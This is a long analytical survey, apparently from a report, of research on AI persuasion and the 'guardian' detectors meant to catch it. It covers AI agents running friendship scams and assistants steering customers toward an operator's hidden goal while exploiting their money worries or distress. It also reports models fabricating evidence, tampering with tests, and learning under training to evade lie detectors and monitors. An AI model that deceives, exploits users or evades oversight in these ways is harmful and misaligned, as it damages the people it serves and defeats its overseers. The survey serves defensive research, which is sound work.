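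The researchers then tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. They asked 22 people to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, with friendship in place of romance. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the participants (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners (p = 0.007).

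This is weak evidence that AI would outdo professional scammers. The sample was small, the human partners had only six hours of training, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. The timing matters more for a guardian, because the request came only on the last day, after six days of friendly conversation.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether existing moderation tools would recognise such conversations. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues with 30 to 50 turns a day, covering the scam up to the point where money becomes involved. Human experts checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers gave each message separately to Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message in it was flagged.

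The tools flagged 2.0%, 18.8% and 1.6% of the dialogues. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every alarm was false. In one case, OpenAI's tool had classified affectionate teasing as harassment. They therefore report that the tools detected none of the scams. Counting every flagged dialogue as a detection would give OpenAI's tool a rate of 18.8%, but a harassment alarm would not have helped the victim. Each dialogue has at least 210 turns, so a tool that wrongly flags fewer than one message in a thousand could flag 18.8% of the dialogues by chance.

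None of these tools was built to detect false friendships. OpenAI's and Google's look mainly for toxic or harmful language. Llama Guard flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but its categories don't cover friendliness with a hidden purpose. No persuader was optimising against the tools, so the result shows that a scam can get past a message-by-message filter without deliberate evasion. It doesn't show how well a guardian that reads the whole conversation would do.

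Gressel and colleagues recommend detectors that look for patterns across a whole conversation, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. A guardian would see the whole pattern only once money came up, when the victim already trusts the scammer and may not believe a warning. If it warned earlier, it would also have to warn about many real friendships.

### A hidden goal behind balanced wording

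A persuader can also hide its goal by writing like a neutral adviser. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Search engine users chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Users of an assistant that promoted the sponsored books chose one 61.2% of the time. Explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the assistant to conceal its intent, people detected the steering less than 10% of the time.

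A guardian might detect what those readers missed. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether software can recognise this kind of steering from the conversation alone. In the chat assistants they studied, the *operator* (the business that deploys the assistant) sets a goal that customers never see.

In each of their 540 scenarios, a customer asks an assistant to help choose between two options. The researchers asked each model up to 20 times what it would recommend without any goal, and kept the scenario for that model if it clearly preferred one option. They then made promoting the other option the operator's goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With the goal of promoting the voucher, it recommended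 the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

The researchers say a reply *pushes* if it steers the customer towards the operator's goal. An *exploitative push* also uses something the customer has revealed, either as a reason or as pressure. Some customers revealed that they were anxious, short of money, poorly informed or without anyone to ask. For comparison, matching customers said the opposite.

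This produced 619,600 replies from 15 models, and two language models labelled the replies. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instruction. The nine open-source models pushed in 13.9% of their replies without a goal and 54.1% with one. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems to support the push.

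Some operators' instructions also told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a balanced adviser. One model with this instruction discussed the costs of a $3,000 laser treatment package with a customer who was short of money. It gave what it called an honest breakdown, then mentioned a payment plan that would let the customer secure the package that day. The open-source models exploited customers' money problems about as much as they had without the instruction to hide the goal, but they no longer exploited distressed customers more than calm ones.

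### How well detectors recognise exploitation

Jiang and colleagues report many of their results as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows the detection rate at each false alarm rate as the warning threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that the detector gives a random manipulative message *X* a higher score than a random honest message *Y*, with ties counting as half:

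AUROC = P(*s*(*X*) > *s*(*Y*)) + ½ P(*s*(*X*) = *s*(*Y*)).

Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But it averages over all thresholds, including those with more false alarms than any user would accept.

A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still make many errors. The researchers tested one detector on a set of replies, 9.1% of which were exploitative pushes. Its AUROC was 94%, but at the threshold they chose, it missed a third of the exploitative pushes, and about a third of its alarms were wrong. That works out to false alarms on only about 3.6% of the other replies.

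A harder test was to separate exploitative pushes from pushes that argue from the merits of the options. Half of the replies were of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Small language models trained on labelled examples were right 79% of the time when they saw only the reply, and up to 83% when they also saw the customer's message. *Zero-shot* judges, which are general models given instructions but no training for the task, averaged at most 62%.

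The 62% is worrying because the guardian that protected people from the AI broker was also an untrained general model. But that guardian could help by warning of any push towards the expensive fund, whereas the judges in this test saw only replies that pushed and had to decide whether each one exploited what the customer had revealed.

Detectors made most of their mistakes with the customers who most needed protection. For open-source models, one detector missed 29% of exploitative pushes when the customer was short of money and 10% when the customer said money wasn't a problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting a worried customer and exploiting the worry involve many of the same words. Detectors also did worse on weaknesses they were not trained on. Their AUROC was 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering all four weaknesses. A persuader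 with information about which weaknesses the guardian was trained on could exploit a different one.

### Who set the goal

The same study tested whether a detector could tell when an operator had set a goal, since models sometimes push an option without one. A regulator would need to know this before blaming the company. The detectors in the table were trained only on replies from open-source models with an openly stated goal, and the figures are for new replies from the same models.

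| Instruction to the assistant | Replies that push | AUROC for exploitation | AUROC for an operator's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated openly | 54.1% | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| Hide the goal, write like a balanced adviser | 26.2% | 89.4% | 61.2% |
| Hide the goal, write like a caring friend | 41.6% | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Hide the goal, give only plain facts | 21.4% | 90.6% | 48.0% |

Hiding the goal barely affected how well detectors recognised exploitation, but it could make an operator's influence almost impossible to recognise. When closed-source models that the detectors had not seen in training wrote like balanced advisers, the detectors' AUROC for recognising an operator's goal was only 53%. The two human annotators were right 56% and 66% of the time on 50 of these attempts to influence the user.

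Much of this failure came from the training examples. Training the detectors on a mixture of four kinds of instruction, including the one to write like a balanced adviser, raised AUROC on the closed-source models from 53% to 84%. But the mixture helped only if it included some way of hiding the goal. Without one, AUROC for the open-source models' balanced replies stayed at about 60%.

Assistants pushed less often when they had to hide the goal, so hiding it may have reduced the operator's influence. Alternatively, they may have steered customers in ways the two labelling models didn't recognise. The study measured what assistants wrote, not what customers decided, so it can't separate these explanations.

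The high scores for exploitation don't cover selective truth either, because a reply counts as exploitative only if it uses what the customer has revealed. An assistant can push the customer by omitting an awkward fact, without exploiting anything. The assistants also didn't adapt to a detector, although the operator told them to hide the goal from the customer. In the closest test, another model reworded the replies to remove the phrases that most often gave them away. This lowered the AUROC for exploitation by only 3.2 points, but that model had no feedback from the detector.

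### A limit on every detector

Better training can't help a guardian if manipulative and honest brokers send the same messages. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that a manipulative broker sends message *x*, and *H*(*x*) the probability that an honest one does. If the guardian flags a set *A* of messages, then

detection rate − false alarm rate = sum over *x* in *A* of [*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)].

The sum is largest when *A* contains exactly the messages that the manipulative broker is more likely to send. Adding any other message would bring in a zero or negative term, and leaving one of these out would lose a positive term. The largest possible sum is the *total variation distance* *d* between the two kinds of broker, so for every guardian

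detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ *d*.

The distance is 0 if both brokers send each message at the same rate, and 1 if they never send the same message. If *d* is 0.2 and users accept a false alarm rate of 5%, the guardian can detect at most 25% of manipulative messages, however capable its model is.

For example, suppose 20% of a manipulative broker's messages contain something that no honest broker would write, and the other 80% are a random sample of honest messages. The guardian can flag every message in the first group without a false alarm. If it then uses its 5% false-alarm allowance to flag messages that honest brokers also send, it catches 5% of the remaining 80%, or another 4% of the total. It detects 24% in all, just below the limit.

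Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used the same distance to find a limit on AUROC for detectors that try to tell AI-written text from human text. Since the detection rate can't exceed the false alarm rate plus *d*, or 100%, the area under the curve is at most

1 − (1 − *d*)² / 2.

For *d* = 0.2, this is 68%. They argued that better language models would write more like people, which would reduce the distance and make reliable detection harder. In their experiments, the estimated distance fell as models grew, but the models were small and the researchers had to simplify the text heavily to measure it.

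Measured results also give a minimum for the distance. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, an accuracy of 79% means the detection rate is 58 percentage points above the false alarm rate, so the exploitative and other pushes in that test were at least 0.58 apart. The zero-shot judges' 62% gives a gap of only 24 points, so they missed much of the evidence in the text. An AUROC of 84% for the hidden operator's goal requires a distance of more than 0.4, so the earlier 53% was a failure of the detector rather than a limit set by the text.

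These estimates apply only to the replies the researchers collected. An adaptive persuader can change *M*, and so reduce the distance, by sending more of what honest brokers send. The limit doesn't measure how much persuasive power it loses by doing so.

*H* is also uncertain, because honest advisers differ. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) similarly argues that human writing has no single standard distribution. It cites an experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%, although the essays now contained AI-written text. The detectors were reacting to predictable wording, which is common in AI text but not unique to it. A guardian that reacts to enthusiasm could similarly flag an honest but excitable broker and pass a calm, manipulative one.

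### More messages and outside facts

The limit depends on how much the guardian sees, so seeing more can raise it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) made this argument in response to pessimism about detecting AI-written text. If two sources differ at all, enough independent samples from one of them will reveal which it is. When the distance between the sources is *d* for one sample, the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/*d*². In one of the paper's experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two.

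Schnell explains that the two papers do not contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens when the sources become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much evidence is needed to tell them apart while some difference remains.

How quickly the evidence builds up depends on how a broker's messages differ from an honest broker's. The table compares two invented brokers, each at a distance of 0.2 from an honest broker for a single message. In 20% of its messages, the first writes something that no honest broker would write. The second mentions a deadline in 60% of its messages, compared with 40% for an honest broker. The messages are independent.

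| Messages | Distance if 20% contain something no honest broker writes | Distance if deadlines appear in 60% instead of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.96 |

After ten messages, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch the first broker at most 94% of the time and the second at most 52%. A persuader therefore has reason to keep its manipulation occasional and statistical, and to avoid anything an honest broker would never write.

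A long conversation also doesn't help if most of it is honest. If a broker writes nine messages exactly as an honest broker would and manipulates only in the tenth, the first nine add no evidence, and the distance for the whole conversation stays at 0.2. More generally, if the messages are independent, the distance for a conversation can't exceed the sum of its messages' distances, so ten messages at 0.02 each give a distance of at most 0.2.

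This rule breaks down when messages depend on each other, as they do in a romance scam. A compliment, a story about a lucky investment and a request to move to another app may each be common in honest conversations, while the combination in that order is rare. A guardian can use the order if it keeps the whole conversation, but not if it checks one message at a time.

Outside facts can raise the distance much faster. An honest and a dishonest broker may state the same fee in the same words, but a guardian that checks a trusted register can tell which one is telling the truth. Extra information can never lower the best achievable distance, because the guardian could always ignore it.

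Jiang and colleagues show this effect by changing what the customer reveals. They took replies that pushed an option, replaced what the customer had revealed with its opposite, and had their labelling models judge the same replies again. The models labelled thousands of replies as exploitative after one version of the customer's message but not after the other. For example, a reply that uses money worries as a reason to buy now exploits a customer who has them, but not one who says money isn't a problem.

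A detector that saw only these replies had to perform at chance, because the same words appeared with both labels. One that saw only the customer's message was right 59% of the time, and one that saw both was right 96%. Many of the swapped conversations were unnatural because the replies no longer matched what the customer had said, but accuracy was still 94% on the natural ones.

### The same message from two advisers

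Suppose two advisers send a customer identical messages recommending a fund and giving three true reasons. One adviser compared the available funds and thinks this one suits the customer best. The other was told to sell it and would have recommended it to anyone. Because the messages are identical, a guardian that sees only the text is equally likely to flag either one.

One answer is that the second message isn't manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by how the influence works. If the reasons are true, relevant and enough to justify the purchase, they influence the customer in the same way whoever sends them. A customer who checks the three reasons and buys because of them isn't harmed by the seller's motive.

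But customers rarely rely on the reasons alone. They also take the recommendation as a sign that the adviser has looked at the alternatives. Suppose each of three funds is equally likely to be the best one for the customer, and the honest adviser identifies it 80% of the time. The seller uses the same words, but its recommendation contains no information about which fund is best, so a customer who follows it gets the best fund only a third of the time. If the seller presents itself as an impartial adviser, it deceives the customer about how informative the recommendation is.

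So the same text can be honest advice from one sender and manipulation from another, to the extent that the customer relies on the sender's judgement. This can be true even when the recommended fund is the best one. Jiang and colleagues did not test such cases, because they always gave the operator a goal that conflicted with what the model would otherwise recommend.

Intent matters less when the message leaves something out. An honest adviser who doesn't know about the fund's three bad years and a seller who hides them may both quote the 21% gain. Only the seller is manipulating the customer, but both give the customer the same false impression. In either case, a guardian that supplies the missing figure helps the customer without accusing anyone.

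Telling the advisers apart requires evidence from outside the message, and the most direct evidence is the seller's instructions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look up a goal instead of inferring it from style. That depends on operators registering all their goals. Schnell similarly warns that a valid signature on a record of how a text was written doesn't prove that the record is complete.

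Another kind of evidence is what the adviser would have recommended under other conditions. An auditor with access to the assistant can remove the operator's goal and see whether the recommendation changes, as the researchers did when they built their scenarios. A platform without that access can compare the recommendations given to many customers. If customers' needs vary so that each of the three funds is equally likely to suit any one of them, an honest adviser would recommend a particular fund, chosen in advance, to ten customers in a row about once in 59,000 times, while the seller would do it every time. The comparison fails if one fund is best for almost everyone.

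The customer can also ask questions. Schnell points out that a finished essay gives a detector a fixed amount of evidence, while someone who can question the writer can choose questions that bring out a difference. The guardian could suggest that the customer ask what the fund's five-year return is, who should not buy it, or what the adviser earns from the sale. A seller that expects these questions can prepare answers, but it then commits itself to specific claims about returns and fees, which the guardian can check.

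## What a persuader learns when it is trained against a detector

A broker's operator who rewrites one pitch until it passes the detector has to start again with the next one. The operator can instead train the model that writes the pitches. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many messages, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of message that score well. If the score includes a detector's verdict, the trained model may write messages that pass on the first try.

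### One objective and three results

Let *V*(*m*) be the persuader's success rate when its model writes in manner *m*, and let *D*(*m*) be the average score a detector gives its messages. Training against the detector looks for the *m* with the highest

*J*(*m*) = *V*(*m*) − *λD*(*m*),

where the weight *λ* sets how much success the operator would give up for a lower score. An operator who wants to evade a guardian can use a copy of it as the detector. A developer who wants an honest model can use the same formula, with the detector's score as a penalty for manipulation. Developers' attempts to train honest models are therefore also evidence about evasion.

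Training can end in three ways, or in a mixture of them:

- *The persuader stops manipulating.* It wins people over with honest reasons, and the detector has nothing to find.
- *It manipulates undetected.* The score falls because the detector misses what remains.
- *It persuades less.* It becomes vague or timid and loses sales in exchange for a lower score.

Honest persuasion and undetected manipulation both have a low *D*, so their *J* differs only by how well they persuade. If undetected manipulation persuades better, training leads to honesty only if the model fails to find such manipulation.

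Researchers in *strategic classification* study a similar choice, made by people who know how a classifier will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Contestant knows the Jury's classifier and changes its own features if a better verdict is worth the effort. The Jury wants its verdict to fit the original features, so every change counts as gaming. This rule is too strict for a guardian, because a broker who stops citing a false deadline deserves a better verdict.

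*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models people who divide their effort between improving and gaming, and shows when an evaluator can get them to improve. According to *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the pattern of choices depends on how hard each option is and how well it works. Moving the classifier's threshold only changes which people choose which option. If improvement is hard enough, nobody chooses it.

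A broker selling a poor fund has an incentive to game the guardian, because an honest pitch would sell little. Lowering the guardian's warning threshold does not remove that incentive, but checking the broker's claims against a register of fees makes gaming less effective.

### Training on persuasion alone

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, first trained persuaders without any penalty (*λ* = 0). Two small open models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Another language model played the juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor model could check for invented claims. The auditor also looked for ten other strategies the researchers classed as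 misaligned, such as distorting real evidence and dictating what the juror should believe.

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive to a sceptical juror whose belief started at 10%. The smaller model raised the juror's belief by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after, while the larger model's average went from 37 to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. One prosecutor cited a surveillance video, in a set of trial records that ends in 1913. The models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

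The models fabricated evidence even though the prompt told them to be honest about what they presented. Fabrication was unusually safe because the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Training on real customers, who might doubt or check a claim, would probably reward fabrication less.

Logical appeals were associated with large shifts in belief, as were fabrication and misrepresentation. The reward depended only on the size of the shift, so training could favour whichever method was easiest to find, honest or not.

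### Three ways to restrain a persuader

Wei and colleagues then tried instructions and examples, penalties, and training to recognise fabrications.

A prompt that defined the permitted and prohibited strategies reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Adding training on examples of clean games increased the reduction to between 16% and 45%. These gains faded once the models were trained on the juror's belief alone. The models used prohibited strategies even when they had identified these strategies as prohibited in their written reasoning.

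The researchers penalized each misaligned strategy the auditor found by subtracting 0.3 from the reward. They also kept the instructions. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps.

| Starting point | Model | Misaligned strategies | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Instructions only | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
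| Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Training without a penalty increased the shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Those runs used a simpler prompt and fewer steps, so the comparison is rough, but the penalised models clearly gained less persuasive power. Clean examples from the more capable GPT-5.4-mini helped because they gave the models effective honest arguments to start from.

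Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty changed what the models did without making them much better at recognising fabrications.

The penalised models appear to have become partly honest and somewhat less persuasive, but they may also have learned to evade the auditor. The same auditor set the penalties and measured the results, so evasion would also have lowered its count. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, some of them played by penalised models halfway through training. This is evidence against widespread evasion, but the sample was small and the reviewers could see the auditor's verdicts when they checked them.

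The auditor also had an easier task than a guardian because it had the full list of evidence and less manipulation to catch. Wei and colleagues' 31 permitted strategies include time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear, so a penalised model could move towards manipulation that this auditor ignored but a guardian would have to catch. Among the penalised strategies, the models gave up coercion more readily than distortion, which suggests that a persuader may become less pushy before it stops misleading people.

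### When a penalty teaches evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up a choice between honesty and undetected lying. Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant knows something relevant and can reveal it or lie about it. In one, a finance chief asks about rumours of a problem with an app, and the assistant knows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The researchers scored a truthful answer at 1 point, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1.

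If the detector catches a share *d* of lies and the model can't influence which ones, a lie earns on average

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

That is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if *d* is below one third. But when the training method let the model try out its own answers, more than 85% of them were deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 75%. The detection rate was an average over the lies in the dataset, and the model learned to tell the lies that the detector missed.

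How often the model learned to deceive depended heavily on the training method. When it learned only from fixed pairs of answers, so that it had little chance to explore, it deceived less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model also kept it truthful with a detector that caught about 68% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of its answers were lies that got past the detector. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies, but reaching that rate meant raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%.

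Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also found evasion when they trained a small model on programming problems, which it could either solve or appear to solve by tampering with the tests. One detector read the model's internal activity, and another was a language model that judged its answers. Even with an ordinary penalty based on either detector, most training runs ended in cheating. Answers that fooled the judge were more likely to include material that made the cheating look legitimate.

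The researchers also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate before training. A model can learn which kinds of cheating a real detector misses, but random errors have no pattern to learn. Against the 90% detector, trying to solve the problem scored about 1.25 points on average, compared with about 0.8 for cheating.

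Evasion also worked against judges not used in training. In runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that weak judges or prompts may explain this. If evasion also transfers between guardians, a persuader trained against one may get past some others without further training.

### Design changes that helped

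Several changes reduced cheating or evasion:

- *A more capable judge.* The judges did about equally well on the fixed test, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Asking judges to reason first helped one and hurt another.
- *A lower threshold.* The detector caught more cheating, at the price of more false alarms.
- *Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them.* This stopped the model from changing its internal activity to fool the detector that reads it, but some runs still cheated in ways the detector missed. It did not help with the language-model judge.
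- *Easier problems.* Without any detector, 60% of runs ended in cheating on an easier set of problems, compared with all runs on the hard set. When honest attempts succeed more often, the model has less to gain from cheating.

Weak penalties didn't stop the cheating, but strong ones gave the model more reason to avoid detection than to do the task. With the strongest penalties, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs of one set-up. This is an extreme case of a persuader avoiding detection by no longer persuading.

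Wong and colleagues tested improved set-ups on two tasks closer to persuasion. In medical chat, where a model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved detectors reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without that reward. In biography writing, where inventing facts could raise the score, the original judge had not reduced inventions at all, but a better judge fully suppressed them. The detector that reads internal activity helped only slightly with the biographies.

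Much of this depends on the trainer wanting an honest model. An evasive operator would choose the opposite settings, with a lot of exploration and no pull towards an honest model. The guardian's developer can still choose a more capable model and a lower threshold, but can't read the persuader's internal activity.

### Adaptation without intent

A persuader can adapt to a guardian that its operator has never heard of. Suppose a seller starts with many pitches and, in each round, uses each pitch in proportion to its past sales. Every pitch sells to 65% of customers who get no warning and 30% of those who get one, roughly the rates in the experiment with 120 participants. The guardian warns customers in 90% of conversations that use an ordinary pitch, but only 10% of those that use an unobtrusive one. Ordinary pitches therefore sell to 33.5% of protected customers and unobtrusive ones to 61.5%.

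If unobtrusive pitches start at 1% of the total, they make up 57% after eight rounds and 94% after twelve. The seller only keeps the pitches that convert, but this is enough to adapt them to the guardian. If one customer in ten has a guardian, unobtrusive pitches take more than 100 rounds to become the majority. Pitches therefore adapt faster when more customers have guardians.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, used a similar kind of selection to train models. Each model had to convince a listener, also a language model, of a false fact, for example that a British artists' society uses Thai as its language. The researchers then trained the model to prefer its successful messages over its failed ones. Although it was never told which tactic to prefer, one model then used flattery in 18% of its messages, down from 29%, and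 used framing more often.

But the gains in persuasion were small. Without a prompted tactic, success rose by 1.25 and 1.56 points for two models and fell by 3.60 points for a third. The experiment had no guardian, so it shows only that selecting for success can change a model's tactics. It doesn't show how quickly this would happen with customers.

The model may not recognise that it is misleading anyone. Wei and colleagues showed their trained prosecutor models claims the models had fabricated and asked whether the claims were true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted the same fabrications as fact. It also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked separately.

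A regulator that looks for intent to evade could therefore miss this kind of adaptation. Comparing the pitches a seller uses on protected and unprotected customers might reveal it, but not if the seller uses the same pitches for everyone.

### The cost of passing

The guardian matters to an adaptive persuader only if getting past it costs sales. Let *V*₀(*m*) be the persuader's success with strategy *m* when there is no guardian. The *cost of passing* is the best success available without a guardian minus the best available with messages that the guardian lets through:

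*C* = max over all *m* of *V*₀(*m*) − max over passing *m* of *V*₀(*m*).

This is the minimal adversarial cost from the work on spam, measured in lost persuasion. If the guardian lets the persuader's best honest pitch through, the persuader can always send that, so it loses at most the difference in persuasiveness between that pitch and its best manipulation.

The persuader can either pass the guardian, which lowers its success rate by *C*, or ignore the guardian and accept its warnings, which lowers the rate from max *V*₀ to *W*, the success rate of its best strategy under warnings. The guardian therefore reduces the persuader's success by the smaller of *C* and max *V*₀ − *W*. In the example, max *V*₀ is 65% and *W* is 30%, so raising *C* above 35 points adds no further protection.

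A detection rate can rank two guardians in the wrong order, as with the two spam filters. In this invented example, guardian A reacts mainly to tone and guardian B mainly to false claims. Messages succeed 65% of the time without a guardian and 30% of the time with a warning.

| | Guardian A | Guardian B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate against a static persuader | 95% | 70% |
| Success of messages that pass | 62% | 40% |
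| Overall success of the static persuader | 31.6% | 33% |
| Success of an adaptive persuader | 62% | 40% |
| Cost of passing | 3 points | 25 points |

Against the static persuader, detector A, which relies on tone, is slightly better than detector B, which relies on false claims. Once the persuader learns to write only messages that pass, B is far better, because the persuader loses few sales by moderating its tone but many by giving up its false claims.

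### What accuracy costs a persuader

The closest evidence on how much persuasiveness an AI loses when it must get past a guardian comes from experiments that restricted AI persuaders to accurate claims. This restriction is like a guardian that catches every false statement and nothing else.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, and by 4.55 points when they also told it to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model mostly followed the accuracy instruction.

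The difference between these figures is about 7.4 points, or 62% of the effect, but a determined persuader would probably lose less. In 14.8% of the accurate-only conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, and people's belief in it fell by an average of 14.4 points. A persuader could avoid those drops in belief by using a model that always argues its side. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it used true facts selectively and kept 64% of the original effect, or about 7.6 points. The loss would then be about 4.3 points, or 36%.

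That estimate of lost persuasiveness could be too low, because GPT-4o may have argued its side mainly where the true evidence was more favourable. It could also be too high, because nobody trained GPT-4o to persuade as well as possible within the restriction, and training might reduce the loss. Even without the restriction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation, though the theories they covered may have had more true facts in their favour.

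Evidence from political persuasion is mixed on whether inaccurate claims help an AI persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that the most persuasive AI set-ups made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all set-ups. But the inaccuracies may have been a by-product of making so many claims. One condition raised the inaccurate share by 2.5 percentage points without making the AI significantly more persuasive.

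*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that the number of checkable claims predicts how persuasive a conversation is. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, which suggests that false claims help too. A persuader restricted to the truth may therefore lose little if it can replace each false claim with a true one. It can do this easily when arguing for a political position with many facts behind it, but not for most conspiracy theories. How much persuasiveness a broker would lose depends on how many true claims favor the fund being sold.

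Requiring accuracy weakened honest persuasion much less. When GPT-4o argued against the conspiracy theories, the requirement reduced its effect from 12.9 to 11.0 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A guardian should also weaken honest persuaders less than dishonest ones, so a test needs to measure how much persuasive effect each group loses in order to pass.

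## Whether a stronger persuader beats a weaker guardian

A broker that runs on a frontier model may face a guardian that runs on a phone. It seems natural to expect the stronger model to win, and the argument for this has three premises:

1. To get past a guardian, a persuader has to predict what it will flag.
2. More capable models predict less capable ones better.
3. The guardian has nothing to go on but the text.

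If all three are true, a large enough capability gap defeats any guardian. This conclusion goes beyond what researchers have found, which is that stronger AI systems can sometimes get past weaker AI checkers.

It also assumes that some manipulative messages get past the guardian and still persuade. Let *V*\* be the success rate of the most persuasive message that the guardian lets through. A more capable persuader gets closer to *V*\*, but only a different guardian or customer changes *V*\*.

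### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared frontier models with 56 elite debaters, who argued for positions on UK policy in text chats. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win cash bonuses. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further. Forty-three debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, and still moved agreement 4.1 points less than the AI did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and a chat with a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

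A persuader this strong could give up a third of its effect to get past a guardian and still persuade about as well as an elite debater.

But the AI's advantage over people came largely from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A guardian can read 294 words almost as quickly as 54, so long messages don't put it at the same disadvantage as the customer.

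A persuader that makes more claims gives the guardian more to check. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. If a guardian wrongly disputes 1% of accurate claims, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 31% of honest conversations with 37 claims and 11% of those with 12.

### Predicting what the guardian will flag

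A persuader with a copy of the guardian doesn't need to predict how it will respond, because it can test messages on the copy. The first premise is therefore false for the persuader that worries designers most. Even a weaker model can beat the guardian by trying enough versions of a message. Prediction matters most when the persuader has no copy and one alarm may end the conversation.

Access to a copy of the guardian can matter more than ability, which weakens the second premise. The best predictor of a guardian is the same model with the same instructions. A broker that runs this copy gets the guardian's verdicts, apart from random variation, while a far more capable model without a copy can only estimate them.

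General ability also doesn't guarantee skill at working out what someone else believes and changing it. Jones and colleagues gave players a task in which they had to infer another party's beliefs and desires and persuade them to act differently. People clearly outperformed OpenAI's o1, although o1 beat people at a version that needed hardly any such inference. o1 is far behind current models, so the result is little evidence of how well today's persuaders would do.

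None of the experiments on guardians asked models of different strengths to predict a guardian's verdicts. The second premise therefore has no direct test.

### Ability and vigilance

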